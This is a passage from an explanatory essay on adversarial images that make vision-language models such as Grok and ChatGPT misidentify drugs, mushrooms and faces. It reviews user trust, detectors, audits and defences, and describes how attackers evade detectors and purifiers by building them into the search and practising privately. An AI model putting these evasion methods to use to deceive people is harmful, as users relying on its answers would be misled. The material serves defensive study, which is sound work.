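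A warning on a specific item generally reduces belief in it, according to the research that He and colleagues review. But their review also describes a "tainted truth" effect, in which a mistaken warning makes people trust accurate content less, and an "implied truth" effect, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that something is true. If Grok warned that some of its answers might be based on manipulated pictures, users might trust its other answers more, including those about altered pictures it had failed to flag.

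None of this research tested the warning that would matter most here, that a picture can look normal to a person while a model identifies it as something else. Most people have probably never heard that this is possible. Explaining it might work better than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because people would know to check whether the model has correctly identified what is in the picture.

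### The untested step

None of these experiments showed people an altered picture together with the false answer it caused. The last step in the ETH Zurich argument, that the false answer deceives a person, is therefore inferred from other kinds of AI error.

It is reasonable to infer that people would also tend to trust a false answer caused by an altered image, since they followed wrong verdicts on headlines and wrong advice about patients, and seldom realised that the advice was bad. However, people can compare an answer about a photograph with what they see, whereas they usually have nothing that contradicts the AI's verdict on a headline. Sometimes the error is obvious, and nobody who recognises Donald Trump will accept that he is Jackie Chan. But a user can't see whether a mushroom is edible or an unfamiliar drug is safe, so the evidence from headlines and medical advice should apply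 fairly well in those cases.

A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could divide people into four groups and show each group either the original or the altered photograph, with either a true or a false answer. Comparing the two groups given true answers would show whether the alteration alone makes people suspicious. Comparing the two groups shown the original photograph would measure how far the false answer persuades them, and the group given both the altered photograph and the false answer would show whether visible traces in the picture weaken that effect. The researchers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards. They would also have to avoid subjects on which a false belief could hurt someone, which rules out the cases that matter most.

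### Doubting answers that are true

The immediate harm is that people believe a false answer. Over time, people who learn that such attacks exist can also stop believing true answers. Publicity alone might cause this, even if few or no attacks occur.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that people treat models' answers with "radical skepticism". That would protect users from altered pictures and from many ordinary mistakes. But people are already too ready to doubt, and more doubt would lead them to reject more correct answers. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's 2025 analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

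Efforts to make people more careful can also make them doubt true information. In survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues in 2024, fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in falsehoods, but they also made true information seem less credible. These experiments concerned news in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would react to a story about images that deceive chatbots.

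Whether a public warning does more good than harm depends heavily on how rare the attacks are. Suppose people ask about 10,000 pictures, and ten of them are adversarial. A warning leads half the people to reject the false answers about those ten, but also leads 5% to reject true answers about the rest. It would then protect five people and make about 500 doubt something true, so general distrust can do a lot of harm when attacks are rare. The real outcome would be better than this, because some of the other answers would be wrong for ordinary reasons and the warning would help people reject those too.

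Grok's verdicts that a post is accurate are also hard to replace. It rated about half of the posts that people questioned as accurate, and when Wack and Warren checked a sample of those verdicts with Perplexity, 84.2% matched. Volunteers wrote 2,981 Community Notes to confirm posts that users had asked Grok about, but X displays only notes that label a post misleading. If people stopped trusting Grok's verdicts that photographs are real, many would have no other confirmation.

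If these attacks became widely known, people could also use them as an excuse to dismiss genuine pictures that embarrass them. For example, if an AI correctly identified a politician in a compromising photograph, the politician could claim that someone had altered it to fool the model. The alterations are hard to see, so an ordinary user would have no easy way to disprove the claim.

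## Can altered images and the answers they cause be detected?

A program may be able to spot an alteration that people can't. It can examine the picture itself, a model's internal response to it, or the answers the model gives. Two numbers measure how well such a detector works: the detection rate, which is the share of altered pictures it catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered pictures it wrongly flags.

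Several recent detectors catch more than 90% of altered images in their designers' own tests. They either do worse against attackers who know about the detector or haven't been tested against them. If altered images are very rare, almost every alarm will be false.

### Measuring the picture

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that computes 51 numbers from each picture and does not use the model under attack. Nine of the numbers describe the balance between coarse and fine detail, because adversarial changes tend to add fine detail. Another 39 measure how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and in which directions. Two summarise edges and texture, and the last measures how far the picture is from a collection of normal ones. A small classifier learns to separate altered from unaltered pictures using only these numbers.

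The researchers used 6,000 pictures for each type of attack, half of them altered. The detector was right 97.8% to 99.85% of the time when it had trained on the same type of attack, and 86.2% to 99.6% of the time on other types. Most of these attacks target ordinary image classifiers, but the researchers also tested pictures that others had designed to jailbreak a vision-language model. When pixel values could change by at most 16/255 of their full range, the detector correctly classified 86.8% of a set containing equal numbers of these pictures and unaltered ones.

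Accuracy alone is a poor measure of false alarms. When half the pictures are altered, a detector with 99.75% accuracy gives false alarms on at most 0.5% of the unaltered ones. At 86.8% accuracy, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 26%. The rate might also be higher on pictures unlike those in the test, such as a scan of grainy film from 1969, which has a lot of fine detail that nobody added to deceive a model.

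An attacker might also avoid adding fine detail. In *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Corbino (2026) measured how strongly brightness varies across a photograph of peppers. Two standard attacks of size 16/255 raised this measure to between 1.9 and 5 times its normal value, but a smooth change of the same size left it within 1% of normal. The test used only one photograph, and a smooth change that deceives a commercial model may be hard to find.

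### Measuring the model's response

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) look for signs of tampering in how CLIP responds to a picture. They measure how similar the picture's embedding is to the embeddings of 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. These 70 scores make up the picture's response profile.

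Phrases with related meanings should get similar scores. To check this, the program links each phrase to its closest neighbours in meaning and computes

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², added up over every pair of phrases i and j,

where sᵢ is the picture's similarity to phrase i, and Aᵢⱼ is zero unless the two phrases are linked. Suppose two of the phrases were "a boat" and "a ferry". A photograph of a ship should match both fairly well, which keeps E small. An alteration that strengthened the match with only one of them would raise it.

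The program also measures how much the profile differs from those of unaltered pictures, and how much the profile changes when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network combines 43 such measurements into one score.

They tested the detector on three collections of small pictures, with three CLIP-style encoders and five types of attack. They report most results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was between 91.0% and 99.95% when the detector had trained on the type of attack it faced. When it had trained on only one type and faced the other four, the AUC was still between 90.1% and 99.8%.

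In one setting, the detector caught 92.85% of altered pictures at a false alarm rate of 5%. Without the measurements of sensitivity to small changes, related phrases and departures from normal profiles, it caught only about 74%.

These results may not apply to the attack in the ETH Zurich study. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks mainly aimed for any wrong label rather than a particular one. If a perception attack aims for an oyster mushroom, the profile might look normal for one, and the detector would then have to rely on the picture's sensitivity to small changes.

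### Comparing descriptions of changed copies

There is evidence that this sensitivity also makes perception attacks detectable. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) tested a detector on three attacks, including M-Attack, a 2025 method that other groups later improved and used against GPT and Claude.

VALD first makes ten changed copies of a picture by cropping it, hiding some of its pixels, blurring it or compressing it. It treats the picture x as unaltered if

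(1/10) · Σ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))) ≥ τ, added up over the ten copies,

where Tₖ(x) is the k-th copy, z is the model's vision encoder and sim is the similarity between two embeddings. The researchers set the threshold τ so that about 5% of unaltered pictures would fail.

If a picture fails, the model describes the original and all ten copies. A second program compares the descriptions and clears the picture if they agree closely enough. Otherwise, a larger language model writes a new description from the details that most of the descriptions share. This larger model never receives the picture, so the alteration can't affect it directly.

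In tests on 1,000 photographs with three small open models, VALD caught 91.2% to 99.9% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the unaltered ones. LLaVA's descriptions of unaltered pictures scored 0.72 for similarity to correct captions. M-Attack cut the score to 0.36, and VALD's new descriptions raised it to 0.67.

VALD raised more false alarms when the researchers tested it on another collection of photographs without adjusting the threshold. Chatbots also receive screenshots, drawings and badly lit photographs, so one threshold may not suit every image.

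Agreement between descriptions doesn't guarantee that they are right. In one case, the model reported three motorcycles for most of the copies when there were two, and the final description repeated the mistake. Comparing descriptions could also miss an instruction attack that has no effect until the user asks about shares. The first step might still flag such a picture, but Kadvil and colleagues tested only attacks that change descriptions.

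### Rephrasing the question

Another approach changes the question instead of the picture. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) do this in *PDA*, which stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation. A language model rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions about visible details. The vision-language model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and the most common of these five is the final answer.

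In one example, an altered picture made a model choose "jeans" over "t-shirt". Questions about the garment's type and which part of the picture it filled changed the answer back to "t-shirt".

The method corrects answers and doesn't flag altered pictures, so it has no detection rate or false alarm rate. On one set of questions about pictures, LLaVA got 86% right with unaltered pictures and 45% with pictures altered at 2/255. The method raised the score on the altered pictures to 75%. At 8/255, it raised the score from 39% to 72%. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer raised the score at 2/255 only from 45% to 49%.

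Xu and colleagues also report gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, but these are weak evidence that the method protects those models. The researchers used LLaVA to make the altered pictures, and they don't report how the commercial models scored on the unaltered versions. On one of the two tests, the method also raised LLaVA's score on unaltered pictures, from 62.5% to 75.8%, so some of the gain on the commercial models may have nothing to do with the attack.

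A strong perception attack should also be harder to correct this way. If the attack makes the model see a death cap as an oyster mushroom, the model can answer all 15 questions consistently about an oyster mushroom. The simpler questions could still help, because a user who can't tell whether a mushroom is edible can see whether it grows on wood or has a ring around its stem. If the model gets such details wrong, the user has a reason to distrust its answer about edibility.

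### Asking a second model or searching the web

A second model is a good check only if it tends to make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to make alterations that affect several encoders at once. A second model with a similar encoder is therefore likely to make the same mistake, as five of the six models did with Roaccutane.

In the identity test, Grok named the attacker's chosen person for 49 of the 90 pictures and Qwen did for 44. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would name that person for about 24 pictures. The paper doesn't report the actual overlap, which could be anywhere from 3 to 44. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

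Reverse image search has the same weakness, so it is not an independent check. Google identified Donald Trump correctly until the researchers altered his photograph to match Elon Musk. When they altered a photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy to match a computer-generated face, Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic results.

A text search is more independent if the search words don't come from the model's reading of the picture. Someone who reads the drug's name on the box and types "Roaccutane pregnancy" will find the warning regardless of how the image was altered.

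A program could do something similar by reading the text in the picture and comparing it with the model's answer. If the box is labelled "Roaccutane" and the answer is about Natalben, one of them is wrong. This looks promising because models could still read the headline on an altered news page. The researchers didn't turn this into a detector, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It wouldn't work on pictures without text, such as a mushroom or a face with no caption, and an attacker could add misleading words to the picture.

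### Showing a model both pictures

Zhang and colleagues showed Claude, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking a picture of a woman beside an altered copy of it, and all three models identified the pictures as different people. When the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, all three chose the right one and pointed to visible noise, but still didn't recognise it as a copy of the other.

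A model can have evidence that a picture was tampered with and still not use it when identifying what the picture shows. A developer could make an assistant look for adversarial noise before it answers. However, the researchers give examples but no success rate, and choosing between two pictures is much easier than judging one. Three models guessing at random would all be right about a given pair one time in eight.

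Users rarely have the original image. When they do, a program can subtract it from the altered one and display the changes, without using an AI model.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose people send a chatbot a million pictures, and ten of them are adversarial. A detector that catches 95% of altered pictures will find nine or ten. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it will also flag about 10,000 of the other 999,990. The chance that a flagged picture is really altered is

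r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f),

where r is the share of pictures that are altered, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. In this example it is about one in 1,050. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

Kadvil and colleagues measured the same effect on a smaller scale. About 96% of VALD's alarms were real when half the pictures in their test were altered, but the figure fell to about 57% when only 5% were altered. Altered pictures presumably make up far less than 5% of those people send to chatbots.

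A second detector helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. With the same rates as the first, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and still leave nine true alarms. But in practice, the same grainy or heavily compressed photographs would probably set off both.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. If a platform labelled all 10,000 pictures as manipulated, it would mislead far more people than it protected. In VALD, a false alarm only slows the model down, and the model's descriptions of unaltered pictures stayed as accurate as before. An unflagged picture took 1.9 seconds, and one that went through every step took 22.9. If 5% of pictures went through every step, the average would be about 3 seconds, compared with 1.8 without the detector.

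A detector is also much more useful on pictures already under suspicion. If half of a fact-checker's suspicious pictures were altered, about 99% of the alarms from the detector in this example would be correct.

### Attackers who know about the detector

These calculations assume that the detection rate stays the same when attackers know about the detector, but historically it has fallen. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and evaded all of them.

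Researchers evaded detectors by including them in the search for an altered image. In one attack, they treated "altered" as an extra label the system could give, then looked for a small change that produced the label they wanted and avoided the "altered" label. One detector had caught 98% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack ignored it. Once the search took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger.

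Blurring the picture first didn't help either, because attacks that included the blur in the search for an adversarial image needed no larger changes than before. So the finding that slight blur defeats many of the newer images may not hold once attackers plan for it.

A detector that resists one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on one detector, it still caught 60% of the altered pictures. After they changed how the attack's search scored its progress, 98% of attacks evaded it.

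These detectors are old, and the images were at most 32 pixels on each side. It is unclear whether anyone has tried as hard to beat the newer methods.

| Method | Attack that took account of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (picture measurements) | None | Unknown |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far (response profiles) | Attacks with the detector included in the search | Average AUC of 79% and 84% on two collections |
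| Kadvil and colleagues (changed copies) | Only M-Attack, which is designed to survive cropping | At least 95.5% caught |
| Xu and colleagues (rephrased questions) | Attacks averaged over rephrasings, simpler questions or both | 70% to 74% of answers right, compared with 75% under the ordinary attack |

With an AUC of around 80%, the response-profile detector would catch only about 12% to 18% of altered pictures at a false alarm rate of 1%, assuming the scores of altered and unaltered pictures follow two bell curves of equal width. In the example of a million pictures, it would find one or two of the ten altered ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report a detection rate for this test, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Their detector still did better than four older ones under similar attacks.

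A fuller test might find that VALD can be defeated. When Kadvil and colleagues used only cropping to make the copies, M-Attack damaged the descriptions as badly as it did with no defence. Using a mixture of changes protected the descriptions, but an attacker could prepare for that mixture too. Nobody has yet reported such an attack on the whole system.

The results for rephrased questions look stronger, but one is suspicious. An attack that prepares for both the rephrasing and the simpler questions should do at least as well as an attack that prepares for either alone. It did worse, leaving 74% of answers right, compared with 72% and 70% for the attacks that prepared for only one. The differences may be due to chance, or the search may have been too weak to find the best attack. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, acknowledging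 that the tests of its jailbreak detector can't fully anticipate attacks on the internal numbers the detector uses.

Keeping a detector secret would help only somewhat. Carlini and Wagner trained a similar system of their own and attacked that, which let them evade a detector they had not inspected. An attacker could still test pictures privately before posting them.

Still, a detector can make an attack harder. The most effective of the ten detectors forced Carlini and Wagner to make changes about five times larger on small colour photographs. Those changes were still invisible, but the ETH Zurich pictures already have traces that people can sometimes see. An attacker who also had to evade a detector might need changes that people would notice. No published test has measured this on a commercial model.

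### Investigating a false answer afterwards

The rarity of attacks is less of a problem for an investigator, who starts with a particular picture and a particular false answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishonest seller who alters a product photograph and wants it to look like a routine upload if an auditor inspects it later. A shopping assistant might recommend the seller's cheap watch because the altered photograph matches a Rolex.

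An auditor would first have to confirm that the assistant gave the reported answer. The company's own record is much better evidence of this than a customer's screenshot. The auditor would also need the exact file the model received, because a copy saved from the website may have been compressed again.

The next step is to show that the alteration caused the answer. The auditor could give the same version of the model the altered photograph, the original, and the original with random noise of the same strength, asking the question many times with each. If only the altered photograph consistently led to the recommendation, it would be fairly clear that the alteration was the cause. The auditor cannot run this test if the company has withdrawn that version of the model.

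The seller might blame compression or a bad camera. To test this, the auditor could compare the embeddings of the original and altered photographs in several public encoders. Ordinary damage is unlikely to move a cheap watch towards a Rolex in all of them. Without the original, the evidence is weaker, because encoders also make mistakes on unaltered photographs. The original may be hard to find, because the alteration can make reverse image search return the wrong results. A signed copy from the camera or an archive would solve that problem.

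Identifying who altered the image is harder. The pixels contain no record of who changed them, and whoever posted the picture may have copied it in good faith. Upload records could show where it first appeared. The AI company's records might also show one account submitting many nearly identical versions shortly beforehand, as an attacker would when testing which ones work. An attacker who tested only on a downloaded model would leave no record of those tests with the company.

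The same records could show how many people received the false answer. To answer all these questions, a company would have to keep the pictures, the users' questions, the replies and the model versions long enough to investigate. That would seriously intrude on people's privacy when the pictures include their medicines and faces. Keeping only a hash of each file would be less intrusive and would let the company count identical copies, but nobody could rerun the test from a hash.

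## Can models be made to resist altered images?

Detectors and company records can expose an attack, but they don't make the model harder to fool. Other defences try to, either by retraining the model so that small changes to an image no longer move its embeddings far, or by cleaning the image before the model processes it. Retraining gives partial protection but often makes the model worse on ordinary images. Cleaning works best against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

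### Training on altered pictures

The most dependable defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered to fool it. For each training picture, a program first searches for the alteration that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. If L is the error, x a training picture and δ the alteration, the program looks for the weights θ that make

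max L(θ, x + δ), averaged over the training pictures,

as small as possible, where the maximum covers every δ within the perturbation budget. The search makes this expensive. Ten rounds of search need ten slope calculations before the usual one that adjusts the weights, so each training step takes about eleven times as much work.

Training a whole vision-language model this way costs more than most researchers can afford. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore retrained only the vision encoder. Their method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP, F₀, and trains a new encoder, F, so that

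‖F(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖²

stays small even for the worst alteration the search can find. The embedding of an altered picture should, in other words, stay close to the one that the original encoder gives the unaltered picture. The new encoder's output resembles the old one's, so a developer can put it into a model such as LLaVA without retraining anything else. With changes of up to 4/255, the worst alterations moved the original encoder's embedding by an average squared distance of 904. They left the new encoder's embedding only 82 away from the correct one.

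A newer method, DAFT, adds the goal of keeping the altered picture's embedding closer to the picture's own caption than to the most similar wrong caption. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares DAFT with FARE and with TeCoA, an older method that uses category names, all trained on the same photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 11 collections of pictures to label and four sets of questions for LLaVA.

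| Encoder | Labels, unaltered | Labels, altered at 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, altered at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 16.5 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 21.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

The attackers in this test had full access to the model, and any wrong answer counted as a success. An attacker who can't inspect the model, or who needs it to state a particular falsehood, has a harder task, so the table probably understates how well these encoders would protect users. Even so, the best score on altered pictures is less than half LLaVA's normal score on unaltered ones.

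### What users would lose

Some of the losses on unaltered pictures are much larger than the average. The original CLIP correctly labelled 79.6% of photographs in a collection of 102 kinds of flower, while DAFT correctly labelled only 46.5%. Telling similar flowers apart is much like telling similar mushrooms apart, so an encoder like DAFT might protect people from altered photographs of death caps but misidentify many more unaltered ones than the original CLIP would.

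The DAFT encoder also made LLaVA worse at reading text in pictures, lowering its score on questions about such text from 45.3% to 25.2%. This defence would therefore weaken a model's ability to read a headline or a medicine box, which is one of the things that made the ETH Zurich attack harder.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested encoders on naturally difficult pictures, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. A company that adopted a robust encoder would make its assistant less accurate for everyone to stop an attack that few users may ever encounter.

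### Building the model around a robust encoder

Much of the loss seems to come from retraining an ordinary encoder late and keeping it close to the original. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, instead used public encoders that other researchers had trained from the beginning on altered versions of captioned web images. They then trained LLaVA to use the new encoder. In one version, they also trained the language part on altered images.

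The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with image changes of up to 8/255. The stronger attack uses several correct answers to guide its search, then retries the images where it failed, using more precise arithmetic.

| Version of LLaVA | Unaltered | Standard attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
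| Encoder robust from the start | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| The same, with altered pictures in the language training | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

This is clear progress, since the last version keeps most of its ordinary accuracy and scores twice as high as FARE under the stronger attack. A larger version of the same robust encoder also loses almost no reading ability. With it, LLaVA correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in unaltered pictures, compared with 42.9% with the original CLIP.

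Malik and colleagues also tried to get LLaVA to produce captions they had chosen, which is closer to making it state a specific falsehood. Nearly every attempt succeeded with the original encoder. FARE gave some protection at 4/255 but little at 8/255, while the two new versions resisted most attempts at both levels. The test used only 25 photographs with three captions each, because each search ran for 10,000 rounds.

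Adversarial training requires an encoder that is already robust, so a company can't simply apply it to an existing product. When the researchers tried it on LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, the model's score on unaltered pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the stronger attack still reduced its score to zero. For a commercial model, that could mean replacing the encoder and repeating much of the training that followed.

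The table also shows why a robustness score is only an upper limit. FARE's score fell from 25.9% to 14.2% because the attack improved, although the permitted change to the picture stayed the same. An even better attack might lower the other scores too.

### Redrawing the picture

Purification leaves the model alone and gives it a redrawn copy of the picture. Weili Nie and colleagues described the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture step by step. DiffPure first mixes random noise into the picture:

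x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The noise drowns the attacker's faint pattern, and the diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in what it covered.

The difficulty with purification is choosing how much noise to add. Too little leaves part of the alteration in place, while too much makes the image generator invent plausible details to replace what was lost. It might, for example, smooth away the ring on a mushroom's stem that helps identify it as a death cap. Purification also takes many runs of the generator for every uploaded picture, which would be slow and expensive for a popular chatbot.

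An attacker can account for the redrawing when searching for an alteration that fools the model. DiffPure's designers reported that a classifier protected this way correctly identified roughly 70% of small photographs altered at 8/255. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim designed attacks that accounted for the redrawing and reduced the figure to roughly 50%.

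Jia and colleagues tested their attack, the strongest published in 2026, against two other learned purifiers, neither of them a diffusion model. On 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, ComDefend, which compresses a picture with one neural network and rebuilds it with another, cut the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 61.8%. The cleaning network DISCO did only slightly better. DISCO helped more against MPCAttack, an earlier 2026 method, lowering its success rate from 69.0% to 38.2%. So a purifier can become less effective as attacks improve, even when nobody has designed them to defeat it.

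### A guarantee for very small changes

Adding random noise without redrawing the picture also helps ordinary models, but Malik and colleagues found that it doesn't protect them against a fully informed attacker. Randomized smoothing instead uses noise to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

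The method adds fresh noise to the picture many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the probability of that answer. An alteration of total size r can lower the probability at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The answer keeps its majority while this stays above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

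R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The total size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the guarantee covers a total change of 0.32. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives a total of

(8/255) · √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

about 38 times as much. Spread evenly over the picture, 0.32 allows each value to change by only about a fifth of one brightness level.

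Neither more noise nor more certainty closes the gap. With p still at 0.9, covering a change of 12.2 would take noise with a σ of 9.5, more than nine times the range from black to white, and nothing of the picture would remain. If 100,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which extends the guarantee to 0.95. That is still about 13 times too small, and the model has to run 100,000 times to answer one question.

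The proof doesn't cover alterations larger than R, though they may still fail. The method also depends on counting answers, which is easy for "Is this mushroom edible, yes or no?" but awkward for a paragraph that the model words differently each time.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice that something is wrong. In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by attacking the company's o1 reasoning models and varying how long they reasoned. In many of the text-based tests, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against those attacks. Exceptions included some harmful requests for which the rules were ambiguous.

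The study also included altered pictures, and the model misread fewer of them when it reasoned for longer. But other researchers had made those pictures in 2023 to fool Google's chatbot Bard. When Yuan and colleagues retested the method behind them, it never succeeded in 100 attempts on any of six commercial models. The comparison is rough, because the retest counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a particular wrong description, while the Bard pictures needed only to cause an error. Still, resisting such weak attacks is little evidence that a model could resist the ones from 2026.

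Yuan and colleagues ran their own, much stronger attack on three commercial models with reasoning off and on, using the same 1,000 pairs of pictures. The thresholds are the similarity scores an attack needs to count as successful.

| Model | Usual threshold (0.5): off | Usual threshold (0.5): on | Strict threshold (0.9): off | Strict threshold (0.9): on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% | 12.1% | 15.0% |
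| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Reasoning made almost no difference. With reasoning on, the attack on Claude did slightly worse at the usual threshold and slightly better at the strict one, which suggests that these differences are mostly chance. The researchers think reasoning doesn't help because the attack corrupts the picture's embedding before any reasoning starts, so the model works from the wrong content however long it reasons.

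Their request, "Describe this image", gave the models little to reason about. Reasoning should be more likely to help when the input contains a contradiction, such as a box that reads "Roaccutane" around what looks like a different medicine. But it can still fail even then, as when the ETH Zurich group used ChatGPT's thinking mode and the model still called Roaccutane safe in pregnancy.

### The record of broken defences

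Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich expect models to stay vulnerable mainly because of the field's history. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked by disrupting the slope calculation that attacks use to find alterations that fool the model, for example with random steps or with operations that have no useful slope. This stalled the search, but the alterations still existed. The three researchers averaged over the random steps and replaced the operations that had no useful slope with smooth approximations, which let them defeat six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

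Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed to defeat them. Florian Tramèr, who later co-wrote the ETH Zurich paper, and three colleagues still broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had tried to run such tests. Designers may stop attacking a defence too soon because they want it to work.

Adversarial training has survived this scrutiny, but it improves slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores image classifiers against a standard set of strong attacks. On its best-known test, which uses photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and changes of up to 8/255, the top score in August 2023 was 70.69%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, and a method called MeanSparse raised that to 75.28%. Bartoldson's group also predicted that, with more computing power, scores would level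 off at about 90%. They found that people would level off at about the same score, because some alterations to such small pictures make the object unrecognisable.

These are easy conditions for a defence because the classifier only chooses among ten labels. A model that answers any question about any photograph can give many more wrong answers.

The record of broken defences is a limited guide to commercial models. Most of the attacks that broke these defences had full access to the model, which an attacker doesn't have with ChatGPT. However, images made using public encoders already work on commercial models without that access. The strongest attacks of 2026 have mostly been tested on ordinary models and simple filters, so there is little evidence of how well they would work against a large model built around a robust encoder.

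### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that security rarely requires perfect protection. A defence that stops 95% of altered images might discourage most attackers, just as a lock that takes an hour to pick deters most burglars.

The weakness of this reply is that attackers can practise in private. If each new picture has a chance q of getting past the defence, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n pictures works is

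1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each picture has a 5% chance of working (q = 0.05), an attacker who makes 14 pictures has about an even chance of getting at least one that works, and one who makes 59 has a 95% chance. Failed pictures do the attacker little harm because nobody else sees them. Yuan and colleagues made 1,000 altered pictures in three hours on four high-end graphics processors, or about 43 seconds of processor time per picture. At that rate, a defence that cut the success rate from 50% to 5% would raise the average processor time needed for one working picture from about a minute and a half to about 14 minutes.

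Real attempts aren't independent, though, which sometimes helps the defender. An attacker who wants ChatGPT to reject one famous photograph has to keep using that photograph, and a robust model might resist every version of it. But an attacker who wants it to approve a poisonous mushroom can try hundreds of different photographs.

A defence is more useful if it forces the attacker to make larger changes, because a conspicuous alteration stays conspicuous however many times the attacker tries. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier findings that alterations strong enough to fool robust models tend to contain visible features of the target. If this also holds for robust vision-language models, an attacker who wants a model to mistake a death cap for an oyster mushroom would have to make it look like one to people as well. The image would then be an ordinary doctored photograph, and other people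 could at least see what was wrong with it.
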